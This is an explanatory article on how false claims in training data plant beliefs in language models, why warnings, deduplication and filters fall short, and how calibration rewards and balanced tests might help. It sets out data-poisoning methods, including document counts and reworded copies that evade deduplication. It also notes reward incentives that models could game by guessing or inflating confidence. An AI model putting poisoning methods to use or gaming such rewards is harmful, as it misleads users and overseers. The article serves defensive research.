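The results depended on how plausible the claim was. The last column comes from a strict version of the third test, run on a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

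| Type of claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Could a probe tell it from real knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Mostly | No, for every claim |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly | No, for three claims of five |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly | Yes |
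| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

For comparison, the researchers also put the claims in the prompt of a model they had not finetuned and told it, as persuasively as they could, that the claims were true. This model also used the claims in its tasks, but often gave them up under pressure. The finetuned models usually defended the claims, sometimes by citing supporting details from the documents.

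The researchers had Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, think for longer and look for contradictions, but it changed sides during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Larger models held the planted claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

The false belief usually appeared after training on somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, so five pages about a takeover would probably not be enough to create one. A propaganda network that publishes tens of thousands of articles a week could easily reach that number. The threshold for real training data may be quite different, however, because half of the documents in this experiment were about a single claim, while a web crawl mixes each claim with trillions of tokens of other text.

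### False events after the cutoff

No probe could tell false claims about events after the model's cutoff from real knowledge, probably because the model had learned nothing about those events that could compete with the claims. A false claim about 2022, by contrast, has to compete with what the model has already learned about that year. Slocum and colleagues made the test hard to pass by planting 20 false claims and 20 true ones in the same model and adding 20 facts they had not planted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the last.

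Two details of the experiment make this result less dramatic than it sounds. The researchers built these claims by writing documents in which surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, had not happened. The model already leaned towards the false version before it was trained on these documents, because the status quo usually continues. The model also declined to answer questions about these events 50% of the time before the training and 20% afterwards, on the grounds that they came after its cutoff, and the researchers scored only the questions it answered.

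Training on these documents made the model deny events that had happened, which shows that poor training text can cause denial as well as credulity. A model trained on pages claiming that Maduro was still in power would have had a reason beyond its old training data to reject the news of his capture. The tested model also abstained less often, which is a bad sign because its old answer, that the event came after its cutoff, was the right one for a model with no trustworthy evidence.

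Real training data has a similar weakness in its coverage of the last weeks before the cutoff, because a crawl may collect a made-up report but end before anyone corrects it.

### What the documents look like

Training can change a model's beliefs even when the model can recognise the text as poor. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama model to rate how machine-written 40 of the training documents looked. For most claims, it rated them as highly artificial, often nearly as artificial as documents with an explicit warning at the top. Training on these documents still changed its beliefs. Afterwards, it rated documents about the planted claim as more realistic, in some cases more realistic than ordinary web pages.

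The model could evidently recognise the text when asked, but that ability had little effect on what it learned. The researchers could not tell whether the model doesn't assess documents during training or whether its assessments make little difference to the updates.

The apparent authority of the sources mattered just as little. Belief was about the same whether the documents attributed everything to well-known people and institutions, used invented names, or gave no names or affiliations. By contrast, Schuster and colleagues found that a model reading conflicting sources in a prompt favours institutions, at least until somebody repeats the other side's text. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened belief somewhat, but it also made the documents vaguer. Belief depended most on whether the documents agreed with one another and how directly they stated the claim.

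### Warnings, negation and corrections

A warning in the text is much less effective than a reader would expect. Mayne and colleagues (May 2026) found that models' belief in fabricated claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6% after training on documents that called the claims false.

Slocum and colleagues had found much the same in 2025. They put a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the notices.

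The training loss helps explain this. If every training document about the takeover begins with a warning, the model can lower its loss by making the takeover more probable only in text that follows a warning, or by making it more probable everywhere. Both changes fit the training documents equally well, since no document discusses the takeover without a warning. When a user later asks about the takeover without including a warning, a model that has made the second change will answer that it happened.

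Labeling did work when the researchers trained the model on conversations in which an instruction gave the false facts, called them false, and told the model to pretend they were true. When asked without that instruction, the model did not believe the claims at all. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. Putting the same instruction at the top of a document instead of a conversation reduced belief but did not eliminate it. Web pages rarely come with instructions to pretend, so this method is more useful for writing training examples than for cleaning up crawled web pages.

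In an informal follow-up on a single claim, an experimenter reported that attributing the claim to a fiction writer, or having a credible expert reject it, did more to keep the model from believing it than simply stating that the document was false. The experimenter later thought most of the difference came from phrasing and from the model learning to disbelieve that one claim, and found it hard to make general-purpose denials work.

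Putting the negation inside the sentence seems to help partially. In a small side experiment in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a model on statements that an invented name either "is" or "is not" a certain famous person. When they asked who the name referred to, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. When they asked about the person's life, such as which country the person had lived in, they found no such difference.

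A correction that states what happened works better than a warning. Tian and Rizoiu's *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) used real Facebook posts about the 2019–20 Australian bushfires, which claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken some form of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a Qwen model on the false posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, three times each. They then asked each trained model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires.

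| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts did not mention arson, and those ten produced 13 of the 15 false answers. Only seven of the false answers gave the original figure of 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for 183 would have missed more than half of the false answers.

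The researchers also varied the number and the wording separately, and found that the model learned the story more reliably than the number. Passages about "arrests for arson" led the model to assert arrests in 58% of answers when the number was the correct 24, and in 67% when it was 183. Passages that described charges never led it to assert arrests, even with the wrong number. There were only 12 answers per version, but the pattern was the same in every training run.

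If a typical machine-written news article correctly reports that a mayor resigned but gives the wrong date, a model trained on it may learn about the resignation without learning the wrong date. But if the article wrongly says the mayor was sacked, the model may learn that instead, and correcting the date will not help.

Corrections that come after the false text are less reliable. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then on the true ones. After the correction, the models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. They then played a game in which they answered seven yes-or-no questions and a fixed rule used their answers to pick one of eight cities. The result was the right capital 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than chance (12.5%), compared with 88.4% for models that had gone through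 the same correction but had never seen the false statements.

This result comes from a harsh test, in which false statements replaced the true ones. When the researchers added false statements alongside true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the models still scored 82.7% after correction. Training on more text that didn't mention the countries didn't fix the problem. In one such test, false answers rose from 121 to 146 out of 165.

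### The same claim in a prompt

A model that reads a false claim in its prompt usually attributes the claim to the prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a marked field of Qwen3-8B's system prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source. By this measure, the original model believed 9% of the facts on simple questions. When it went along with a fact, it almost always named the source.

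The researchers wanted to remove that habit because developers sometimes need a model to believe something false during a safety test. They finetuned the model on synthetic documents, each preceded by its own fact in the marked field. The belief rate for facts absent from its training data rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after 10,000.

Events after the cutoff were the exception. Even the finetuned model tended to credit these to the prompt, probably because it had no knowledge to attach them to. Synthetic document finetuning on a single fact did make the model treat such an event as its own knowledge. So when a model reads claims in a prompt, it is most likely to name the source of those about events after its cutoff, but it easily loses the source when it learns such a claim in training.

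For an ordinary chatbot, the original model's habit of saying "According to the text I was given" is better because it lets a user see that the claim rests on one page. The experiment shows that training can remove this habit for many kinds of facts, which developers should consider when they write example answers based on search results.

### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

An older line of research is more encouraging. In work that first appeared in 2023, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from experience that one kind of text is more reliable than another. They used a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights and data about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with random strings. The experiment had two stages.

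In the first stage, the model saw definitions stating which person each string stood for, and separate questions and answers about the strings. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, if "xyz" was defined as Cleopatra with the first tag, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". If "abc" was defined as Socrates with the second tag, the answers about abc described somebody else.

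In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new strings with the same two tags but no questions or answers. All of these definitions were correct, and nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. When later asked about the new strings, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag, because it had learned in the first stage to absorb more from text with that tag.

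The difference was small on questions about people's lives and larger on questions that asked directly whom a string stood for. It grew as the tag became a better guide to accuracy, and disappeared when the tag was right only half the time. It was also stronger in larger models. On the direct questions, the model learned more from definitions with a new tag than from those with the reliable one, which remains unexplained. The researchers used only artificial data and noted that nobody had yet reproduced the effect with the kind of text that real models train on.

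The tags made a difference, but warnings and famous names made little. The most likely explanation is that in the first stage, the model saw thousands of questions on which trusting the second tag led to wrong predictions. In the synthetic documents, by contrast, nothing contradicted the pages with warnings or confirmed the pages that cited famous institutions, so the model had no reason to learn from the warnings or the citations.

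A model that trusts a source less might also need more documents from it to reach the same level of belief. After 40,000 documents, belief in plausible claims was close to the maximum on simple questions, so any such difference would have been hard to see. Measuring belief after a few dozen documents would be a better test, and closer to the amount of coverage a small event gets.

If this explanation is right, a model could learn that a content farm is unreliable because its older stories conflict with the rest of the training data, and then absorb less from its latest stories. But the model would have to recognise the site, and most training text doesn't include the web address it came from.

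### Removing duplicates

Developers already remove many copies before training, mainly to save computing time and limit memorisation. A program can find exact copies by computing a short code from each document and looking for matching codes. For near copies, it groups documents that share many short sequences of words and keeps one from each group.

Removing duplicates can shrink the training data considerably. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, reports removing about 17% of documents as exact duplicates before looking for near copies. News contains more repetition than the web in general. *Merlin* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Lee and colleagues that found exact duplication of 18.6% in a collection of news articles and 6.7% in a general web collection. In that study, removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

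Memorising a passage is different from believing it. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) trained models on invented events, presented either as structured lists of facts or as varied documents such as news articles and blog posts. The models soon memorised the lists, but they answered multiple-choice questions about the events better after training on the varied documents. Part of this improvement also appeared on questions about events the models had never seen, so the models were learning the general style of the inventions as well as the facts.

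There is some evidence that repeated copies strengthen a model's belief. When Slocum and colleagues kept the amount of training the same but repeated a much smaller set of documents, the more plausible claims took hold about as well as before. Removing the repeats should therefore weaken such claims, although none of these studies directly measured how deduplication affects false beliefs.

Suppose 500 sites publish identical copies of a hoax, while 20 newspapers independently report what really happened. Deduplicating the training data leaves one copy of the hoax and all 20 accurate reports, which is roughly how a careful reader would count them. But if each of the 500 sites has a language model reword the hoax, the deduplication program may find few matches and leave close to 500 versions in the data.

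*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that near copies and paraphrased templates remain in training data even after aggressive deduplication. Copied text can also survive when it fills only part of a page. Most developers compare whole documents, according to *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), so a press release pasted into 100 otherwise different articles can remain in the data 100 times.

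*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared the updates that a model receives from documents with the same meaning, such as translations. The updates were more similar in more capable models, so reworded copies act increasingly like exact copies as models improve. A program that finds duplicates by matching wording will therefore miss more of the text that affects the model as repetition.

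The choice of which copy to keep also matters. *K2-V2* preferred documents from curated collections to pages from Common Crawl, and newer documents to older ones. Preferring curated collections favours better sources. Preferring newer documents can preserve a corrected version of an article, but it can also keep a content farm's copy and discard the newspaper's original. *FineWeb2* (2025), a large multilingual collection, removed duplicates and then repeated some documents according to how many copies had been found. This improved general performance, but it could restore some of the extra weight that a widely copied hoax had before duplicates were removed.

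### Filtering

Filters remove pages in the wrong language, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages that a classifier rates as low-quality. They don't check whether claims are true, so a well-written false claim can score well. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that standard filters removed most of the unwanted text they tested but let some through, and that deduplication made no difference.

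A developer could go further and remove everything that looks machine-written. Llama's ratings suggest that this would have caught many of the synthetic documents if someone had asked for the ratings before training. But it would also remove true reports. If a content farm has the only account of a ferry line's closure, a model trained without that page will have no information about the closure. That is acceptable if the model treats the closure as unknown, but a model that treats events missing from its training data as false would deny more true reports.

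Filtering by claim would be more precise, and the bushfire experiment suggests that replacing a false account with a correct one works well. But both methods require someone to know the truth first, and usually nobody has checked the claims about a small event that happened in the last weeks before a training cutoff.

### Training with the source's address

The remaining option is to keep the page and tell the model its source. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the website's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each training document. They calculated the loss only on the document itself, so the model learned to use the address without learning to predict it. For the last 10% of training they left the addresses out, so that the model would also work without them.

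A model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion. The addresses also gave researchers some control over its answers: the model got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when they were preceded by the address of a trivia site, compared with 53.6% for the address of an anonymous message board and 54.7% with no address. The model had learned to produce different kinds of text for different sites.

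Scrambled addresses worked too, so the benefit comes mainly from grouping pages by source rather than from recognisable names. This is reassuring because a propaganda site can call itself the "Boston Times" but can't publish under a real newspaper's address.

Later studies disagree about which other labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full web addresses on 60 billion tokens performed as well as one trained without them on 100 billion, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) got the same reduction in training tokens from a more detailed quality score and concluded that only fine-grained labels speed up training. Using the score and the address together didn't reduce the number further.

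All three studies measured general performance, which is weak evidence about how models treat false news. The closest result is on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Gao and colleagues' model scored 38.5% when trained with web addresses, up from 35.2% without them. An ordinary model trained on 50% more text scored 37.8%, so most of the gain may reflect a better model overall. The researchers also trained each model only once.

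A direct test would combine this method with the two-stage experiment. A developer could train a model on pages labeled with their site addresses, including some sites that other pages often contradict, and then add new claims that each appear on only one of the sites. If the method works, the model should believe fewer of the new claims from the contradicted sites than from the others, even when a user asks about them without giving an address. A new content farm would still have no record for the model to learn from, and its owner can register a new address whenever the old one gets a bad record.

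## How can a model be trained to state the right degree of confidence?

A new content farm has no track record for a model to learn from, but developers can still train the model to state how unsure it is about the site's reports. They ask it for probabilities, compare these with what turned out to be true, and reward it according to how closely they match. This works only if the model can't get a higher reward by exaggerating its confidence.

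### Scoring a credence

The **Brier score** is the average squared difference between credences and outcomes, so lower is better. It is the measure used earlier to compare the calibrated forecaster with somebody who gave every claim a credence of 0.

Suppose a model's real credence in a claim is p, but it states q. With probability p the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it is false and the penalty is q². The expected penalty is therefore:

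p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The choice of q affects only the term (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. Stating the true credence therefore gives the lowest expected penalty. Statisticians call a score with this property a **proper scoring rule**.

Squaring the distance between the credence q and the outcome is essential. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be p + (1 − 2p)q. For the takeover reported by a single content farm, where p is 0.09, this is smallest at q = 0. A model trained on this penalty would learn to give a credence of 0 to every claim with a probability below 50% and a credence of 1 to every claim above it.

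The Brier score removes that incentive, but stating 0 for an unlikely claim adds little to the expected penalty. If the credence is 0.09, the expected penalty is 0.082 for stating 0.09 and 0.090 for stating 0. The logarithmic score is also proper, and it penalizes this error much more heavily. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, so a model that states 0 for a true claim receives an infinite penalty.

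*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with several of these rules as rewards, testing them on 965 forecasting questions not seen in training. Every trained version had a better Brier score and better calibration than the original model. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score gave the best calibration.

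### Adding the score to the reward

In reinforcement learning on questions with a known answer, the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty from this reward:

reward for a right answer = 1 − (1 − q)²

reward for a wrong answer = −q²

Here q is the model's stated probability that its answer is right. If the true probability is p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, where it equals p². An answer with a 70% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.49, and one with a 40% chance has an expected reward of 0.16, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

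The point for a right answer is necessary because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence in it. The logarithmic score has this problem even with the extra point. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while the absurd answer would score 0. The problem doesn't arise when the claim is fixed and the model only states a probability.

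The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 20,000 questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A full answer depended on two particular paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both from two thirds of the examples, so the model often had too little evidence.

To measure **expected calibration error**, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. An error of 0.37 is an average gap of 37 percentage points. The unfamiliar questions in the table come from six other tests, on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science.

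| Training | Right, familiar questions | Calibration error | Right, unfamiliar questions | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

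The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, the usual reward made calibration worse than before training, while the Brier penalty roughly halved the original error, leaving an average gap of 21 points, which is still large. The trained model also sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers, as if it gave a 70% chance that a mayor had resigned and a 60% chance that she was still in office.

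Prompting helped much less than training. When the researchers told the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to reason about its uncertainty, its error on familiar questions fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without such reasoning.

### When to answer and when to abstain

Most tests of language models don't require a credence. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models learn to guess as a result. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, and an abstention earns none, so never abstaining gives the highest average score.

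The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking scale might still score an admission of ignorance below an answer with some invented facts. Suppose two models know the same things, but one abstains when unsure and the other always guesses. The guesser will rank higher on nearly all these tests, which developers use to compare and improve their models. Adding a few special tests for invented facts would not remove this advantage.

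Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and to penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model's credence in its answer is c, answering earns more than abstaining on average when:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by 1 − t gives c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The model should therefore answer only when its credence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. (The paper gives 2 points for 0.75, which is a slip.)

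The same rule has to apply to the claim that an event happened and the claim that it didn't. If the model's credence in the takeover is 9%, its credence that the takeover did not happen is 91%. The rule then allows a flat denial at a threshold of 0.9, but at a threshold of 0.95, with a penalty of 19 points, the model should abstain. A test that penalised false assertions but not false denials would again give the model an incentive to deny everything.

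This rule is closely related to the Brier penalty. Suppose an examiner picks t at random between 0 and 1 and multiplies all the points by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. A model that answers whenever t is below q earns q − q²/2 on average if it is right and loses q²/2 on average if it is wrong. Doubling these amounts gives exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. Training a model to respect every threshold is therefore another way to train it to state calibrated credences.

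Models respond imperfectly to a stated confidence threshold for answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that, without instructions, Google's Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. When the researchers stated a threshold, the model adjusted to it but gave too little weight to its own confidence. A 1-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

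Web search does not remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess whenever the search doesn't settle the question.

### Confidence after a web search

Searching can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on general-knowledge questions. The model got 15.5% right without search, 34.3% with search, and 43.1% after reinforcement learning to use the search tool. But on the questions it got wrong under all three conditions, its average stated confidence rose from 88% without search to 90% with search and 95% after the training.

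A tool for running code had the opposite effect, lowering the model's confidence in its wrong answers from 97% to 87% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. A program that fails gives the model a clear sign that something is wrong, whereas a search for a false claim may return pages that support it.

Some systems measure confidence by the probabilities the model gives to its own words, instead of asking it to state its confidence. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) found that retrieved documents inflate these probabilities too, and named the effect copy-inflation. If a page in the input states that the takeover happened, the model can give those words a high probability just because it is copying them. Any training reward based on such probabilities has the same flaw.

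Two teams have adapted the calibration reward to models that search. Xuan and colleagues noticed that Damani and colleagues' reward gives a right answer no more than a wrong one when both are stated with zero confidence. They changed the reward so that every right answer earns at least 1 point and no wrong answer earns more than 0. In their tests, calibration rewards cut the calibration error by up to 68%.

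Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DualStake*, asked models for their confidence twice, once after the last search and once after the answer. In all four models they examined before calibration training, the first figure was better calibrated. The second mostly followed the first. When the researchers altered a model's internal state where it had stated the first figure, the second moved up to five times as much as when they altered the state at the end of the answer. It therefore makes sense to ask the model how good the evidence is before it answers.

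They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards based on both figures and compared this method with others on eight sets of questions. The last column shows how often a right answer received a higher confidence than a wrong one, where chance is 50%.

| Method | Calibration error | Brier score | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correct answers only | 0.518 | 0.497 | 55% |
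| The same, with confidences rescaled afterwards | 0.151 | 0.249 | 54% |
| Xuan and colleagues' reward | 0.300 | 0.299 | 65% |
| Damani and colleagues' reward | 0.188 | 0.258 | 68% |
| DualStake | 0.178 | 0.220 | 71% |

The rescaled confidences have the lowest calibration error but are almost useless. Always stating 0.5 gives a Brier score of exactly 0.25, so the rescaled score of 0.249 suggests that the method stated values close to 0.5 for nearly every answer. Only DualStake had a clearly better Brier score than a constant 0.5. These were small models answering questions from Wikipedia, so training that nearly eliminates miscalibration on familiar evidence may reduce it much less after a real search.

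DualStake's reward is also not a proper scoring rule. It adds the stated confidence if the answer is right and subtracts it if the answer is wrong, and it counts only confidences between 0.1 and 0.9. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.2 times the stated confidence, so the model does best by stating 0.9. The training still helped, probably because it lowered the confidence of many wrong answers, but a model that fully maximized the reward would stop reporting degrees of confidence. That would be a serious fault for news, where many credences should lie between 10% and 90%.

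### Noisy and conflicting pages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied which kinds of bad passage harm a model's calibration. They gave models a correct passage alone, or the same passage with two others that were irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or contradictory. Contradictory passages harmed calibration most. The models made more mistakes but remained about as confident. Irrelevant passages, which contained no evidence, made the models more confident.

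The team trained four models with 7 or 8 billion weights to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on their own memory when no passage helps or when passages contradict each other. Each model wrote its own training examples, in which it judged every passage before giving an answer and a confidence. The team kept about 2,000 examples with correct judgments and well-matched confidence.

The average calibration error across the four models fell from 0.41 to 0.30. Putting the rules in the prompt without training lowered it to 0.35. Training on the answers and confidences without the judgments of each passage left it at 0.41, so the models seem to have benefited from learning to assess the evidence.

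However, the rule about contradictions would do harm with recent events. If one page reports Maduro's capture and another calls it a hoax, a model with a 2024 cutoff that relies on its memory will answer that he is still in power. Trusting memory is reasonable for the settled facts in the experiment but wrong for anything that happened after training. For news, the model should fall back on a prior that accounts for the time since its cutoff.

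Other researchers have tried to correct confidence without retraining. *When to Trust* (2026) uses counterfactual prompts to expose doubts about the retrieved facts and the model's reasoning, then re-scores the answers. It was designed for structured databases of facts, so it has not had to handle five rewritten copies of the same news article. *EchoSpec* (2026) addresses that problem during the search, by training the search system to look beyond repeated copies.

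An answer can also mislead by leaving out a disagreement between its sources. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures this. A language model splits an answer into single claims and labels whether each retrieved document supports, contradicts or is irrelevant to each claim. One version of the score is the share of claims that have both supporting and contradicting documents. The other averages, over all claims, the share of relevant documents that contradict the claim.

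Suppose five pages report the takeover and a sixth carries the company's denial. One of the six pages contradicts the claim "the company bought its rival", so that claim has a ratio of 0.17. The claim "several sites report a takeover, which the company denies" has a ratio of 0 because the method counts partial support as support. Lower ratios are better, so the claim that mentions the denial gets the better score.

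On ConflictBench, a collection of 2,293 claims with documents, the method correctly judged whether the documents conflicted 93% of the time. Instructions to the models made little difference. When GPT-5.4 Mini wrote reports on 100 disputed subjects, 51% of its claims had documents on both sides, and telling it to hedge and consider all perspectives reduced this only to 50%. For Qwen3-32B, the most detailed instructions raised the share from 54% to 56%.

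Feeding the detected conflicts back to the model was more useful. In a test about common misconceptions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reconsidered 221 answers for which the method had found conflicting documents. It corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. GPT-4.1 Mini corrected only 16 of its 43 wrong answers and changed 8 of its 207 right answers to wrong ones.

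ConflictScore rewards a model for mentioning disagreement, but not for assigning the right credence. It treats all documents equally, so a conspiracy site can create a conflict with an official record. It also cannot account for missing coverage. If five content farms report the takeover and nobody denies it, a flat assertion that it happened gets a perfect score of 0, although the credence should be about 11% even before allowing for the lack of coverage by better sources.

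A related test measures whether a model keeps its answer when given misleading context. *Illusions of Confidence?* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. Adding misleading context reduced the model's accuracy on these questions to 33.8%. For example, the model had correctly named the Brazilian mathematician who was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it changed its answer when other simulated agents agreed on a different name. Giving the same answer every time is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep that answer when the context is misleading.

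The researchers found a better predictor by also asking about related facts, such as other parts of the mathematician's career. Their score multiplies the share of right answers to the main question by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. When simulated agents pressed for a wrong answer, accuracy fell by 17.6% for roughly the third of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8% for those with the lowest.

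They also trained a model to give the same answers with and without distracting context. On 100 newly taught facts, its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the best ordinary method. But they deliberately used only facts that do not change. If a model believes that Maduro is president, holding that belief against contrary context is the fault that produces date disbelief. Training on fixed facts teaches a model to resist false reports about settled history, but not to accept good evidence about later events, which it also needs to do.

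### When the right answer comes later

All of these rewards need a label for whether an answer was right. When a recent event has been reported only on low-quality pages, it may be too early for anyone to know. A proper scoring rule trains a model to match its confidence to how often its answers are labeled right, so errors in the labels distort its confidence.

Suppose content farms report 100 takeovers of tiny firms, of which 50 are real. Better sources confirm 10 of the real ones and refute 2 of the false ones. If a developer labels every unconfirmed takeover false, a perfectly trained model will learn to state 10% confidence. If the developer trains only on the 12 takeovers that were confirmed or refuted, the model will learn to state 83%. Both are wrong, because the right credence is 50%.

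Developers can instead wait for the outcome. In an early example, *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model with 14 billion weights to forecast events, using the Brier penalty to set the reward. When the model gave no usable probability, the researchers tried a penalty of 1, the same as for being certain and wrong, and a milder one of 0.25, the same as for stating 50%. Stating an honest credence p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25, so neither choice rewards a model for withholding a number.

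Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, did this kind of training on a much larger scale. They had a language model turn about 248,000 news articles into questions, such as who would be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, and took the answers from the articles. The model they trained had previously seen only data from before most of these events, so it had to predict them.

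A second language model removed unclear questions and clues to the answers, leaving about 52,000 questions. Over 40% of the selected questions had contained the answer itself, and training with the clues left in made the forecasts worse. The researchers also gave the forecasting model only articles published at least a month before each question resolved. They took these from a fixed archive because a search engine can reveal later information even with a date limit.

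Under Damani and colleagues' reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time. An answer with a 10% chance of being right is worth only 0.1² = 0.01 under that reward, so the reward did little to encourage such guesses. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a right answer, which raised the value to 0.11 without changing the best confidence to state. The share of "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

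Rewarding accuracy and calibration together can still create a conflict between them. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes DCPO, a method that therefore trains the words stating the confidence separately from the reasoning.

The finished model had 8 billion weights and was tested on 302 questions about events from May to August 2025. Its Brier score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size. Its calibration also improved on general tests of facts, science and reasoning, so learning to express uncertainty about future events seems to make a model more careful about other things it doesn't know.

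For reports on poor pages, this training has two gaps. The labels come from outlets such as CNN and Deutsche Welle, so the model never learns about events that such outlets ignore. The articles it reads come from before the event, so it learns to estimate a prior probability but not how much a content farm's report should change that estimate. News outlets also report some events late, so an article from a month before the supposed date may already reveal the outcome. The researchers checked for this in their final test but not in the training data, because of the cost.

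A developer could fill both gaps by saving low-quality pages on the day they appear, asking the model how likely each report is to be true, and giving the reward once a company register or court record shows whether it was. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes FutureWorld, a system that already works this way for forecasts. Its model searches for evidence on open questions and receives the reward after they are resolved. The drawbacks are that feedback is slow and the examples are useful only for a short time, because the outcomes may end up in the next model's training data.

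### A balanced test

To find out whether any of this training works for recent news, researchers need a test that a model can't pass by believing every report or denying every report. The test would pair true and false events from after the model's cutoff that were equally surprising in advance. Each event would have been reported only on low-quality pages at the time. For example, a real takeover of a small firm might be paired with an invented one in the same industry.

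The testers should save the pages before anyone knows the outcomes, so that hindsight cannot influence the selection. They should then establish the truth from records that do not depend on news coverage. To match the events for surprise, they could ask forecasters who have not seen the pages to estimate how likely each event is. They would give the model the saved pages, with their addresses and dates, and a search tool limited to what was online the day the pages were saved.

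The testers should match the pairs only for surprise, so that a model can't succeed by picking the more plausible story but can still use differences in the kinds of publisher, the signs of copying and the gaps in coverage. If the pages about the real takeover and the invented one matched on those too, no model could tell them apart.

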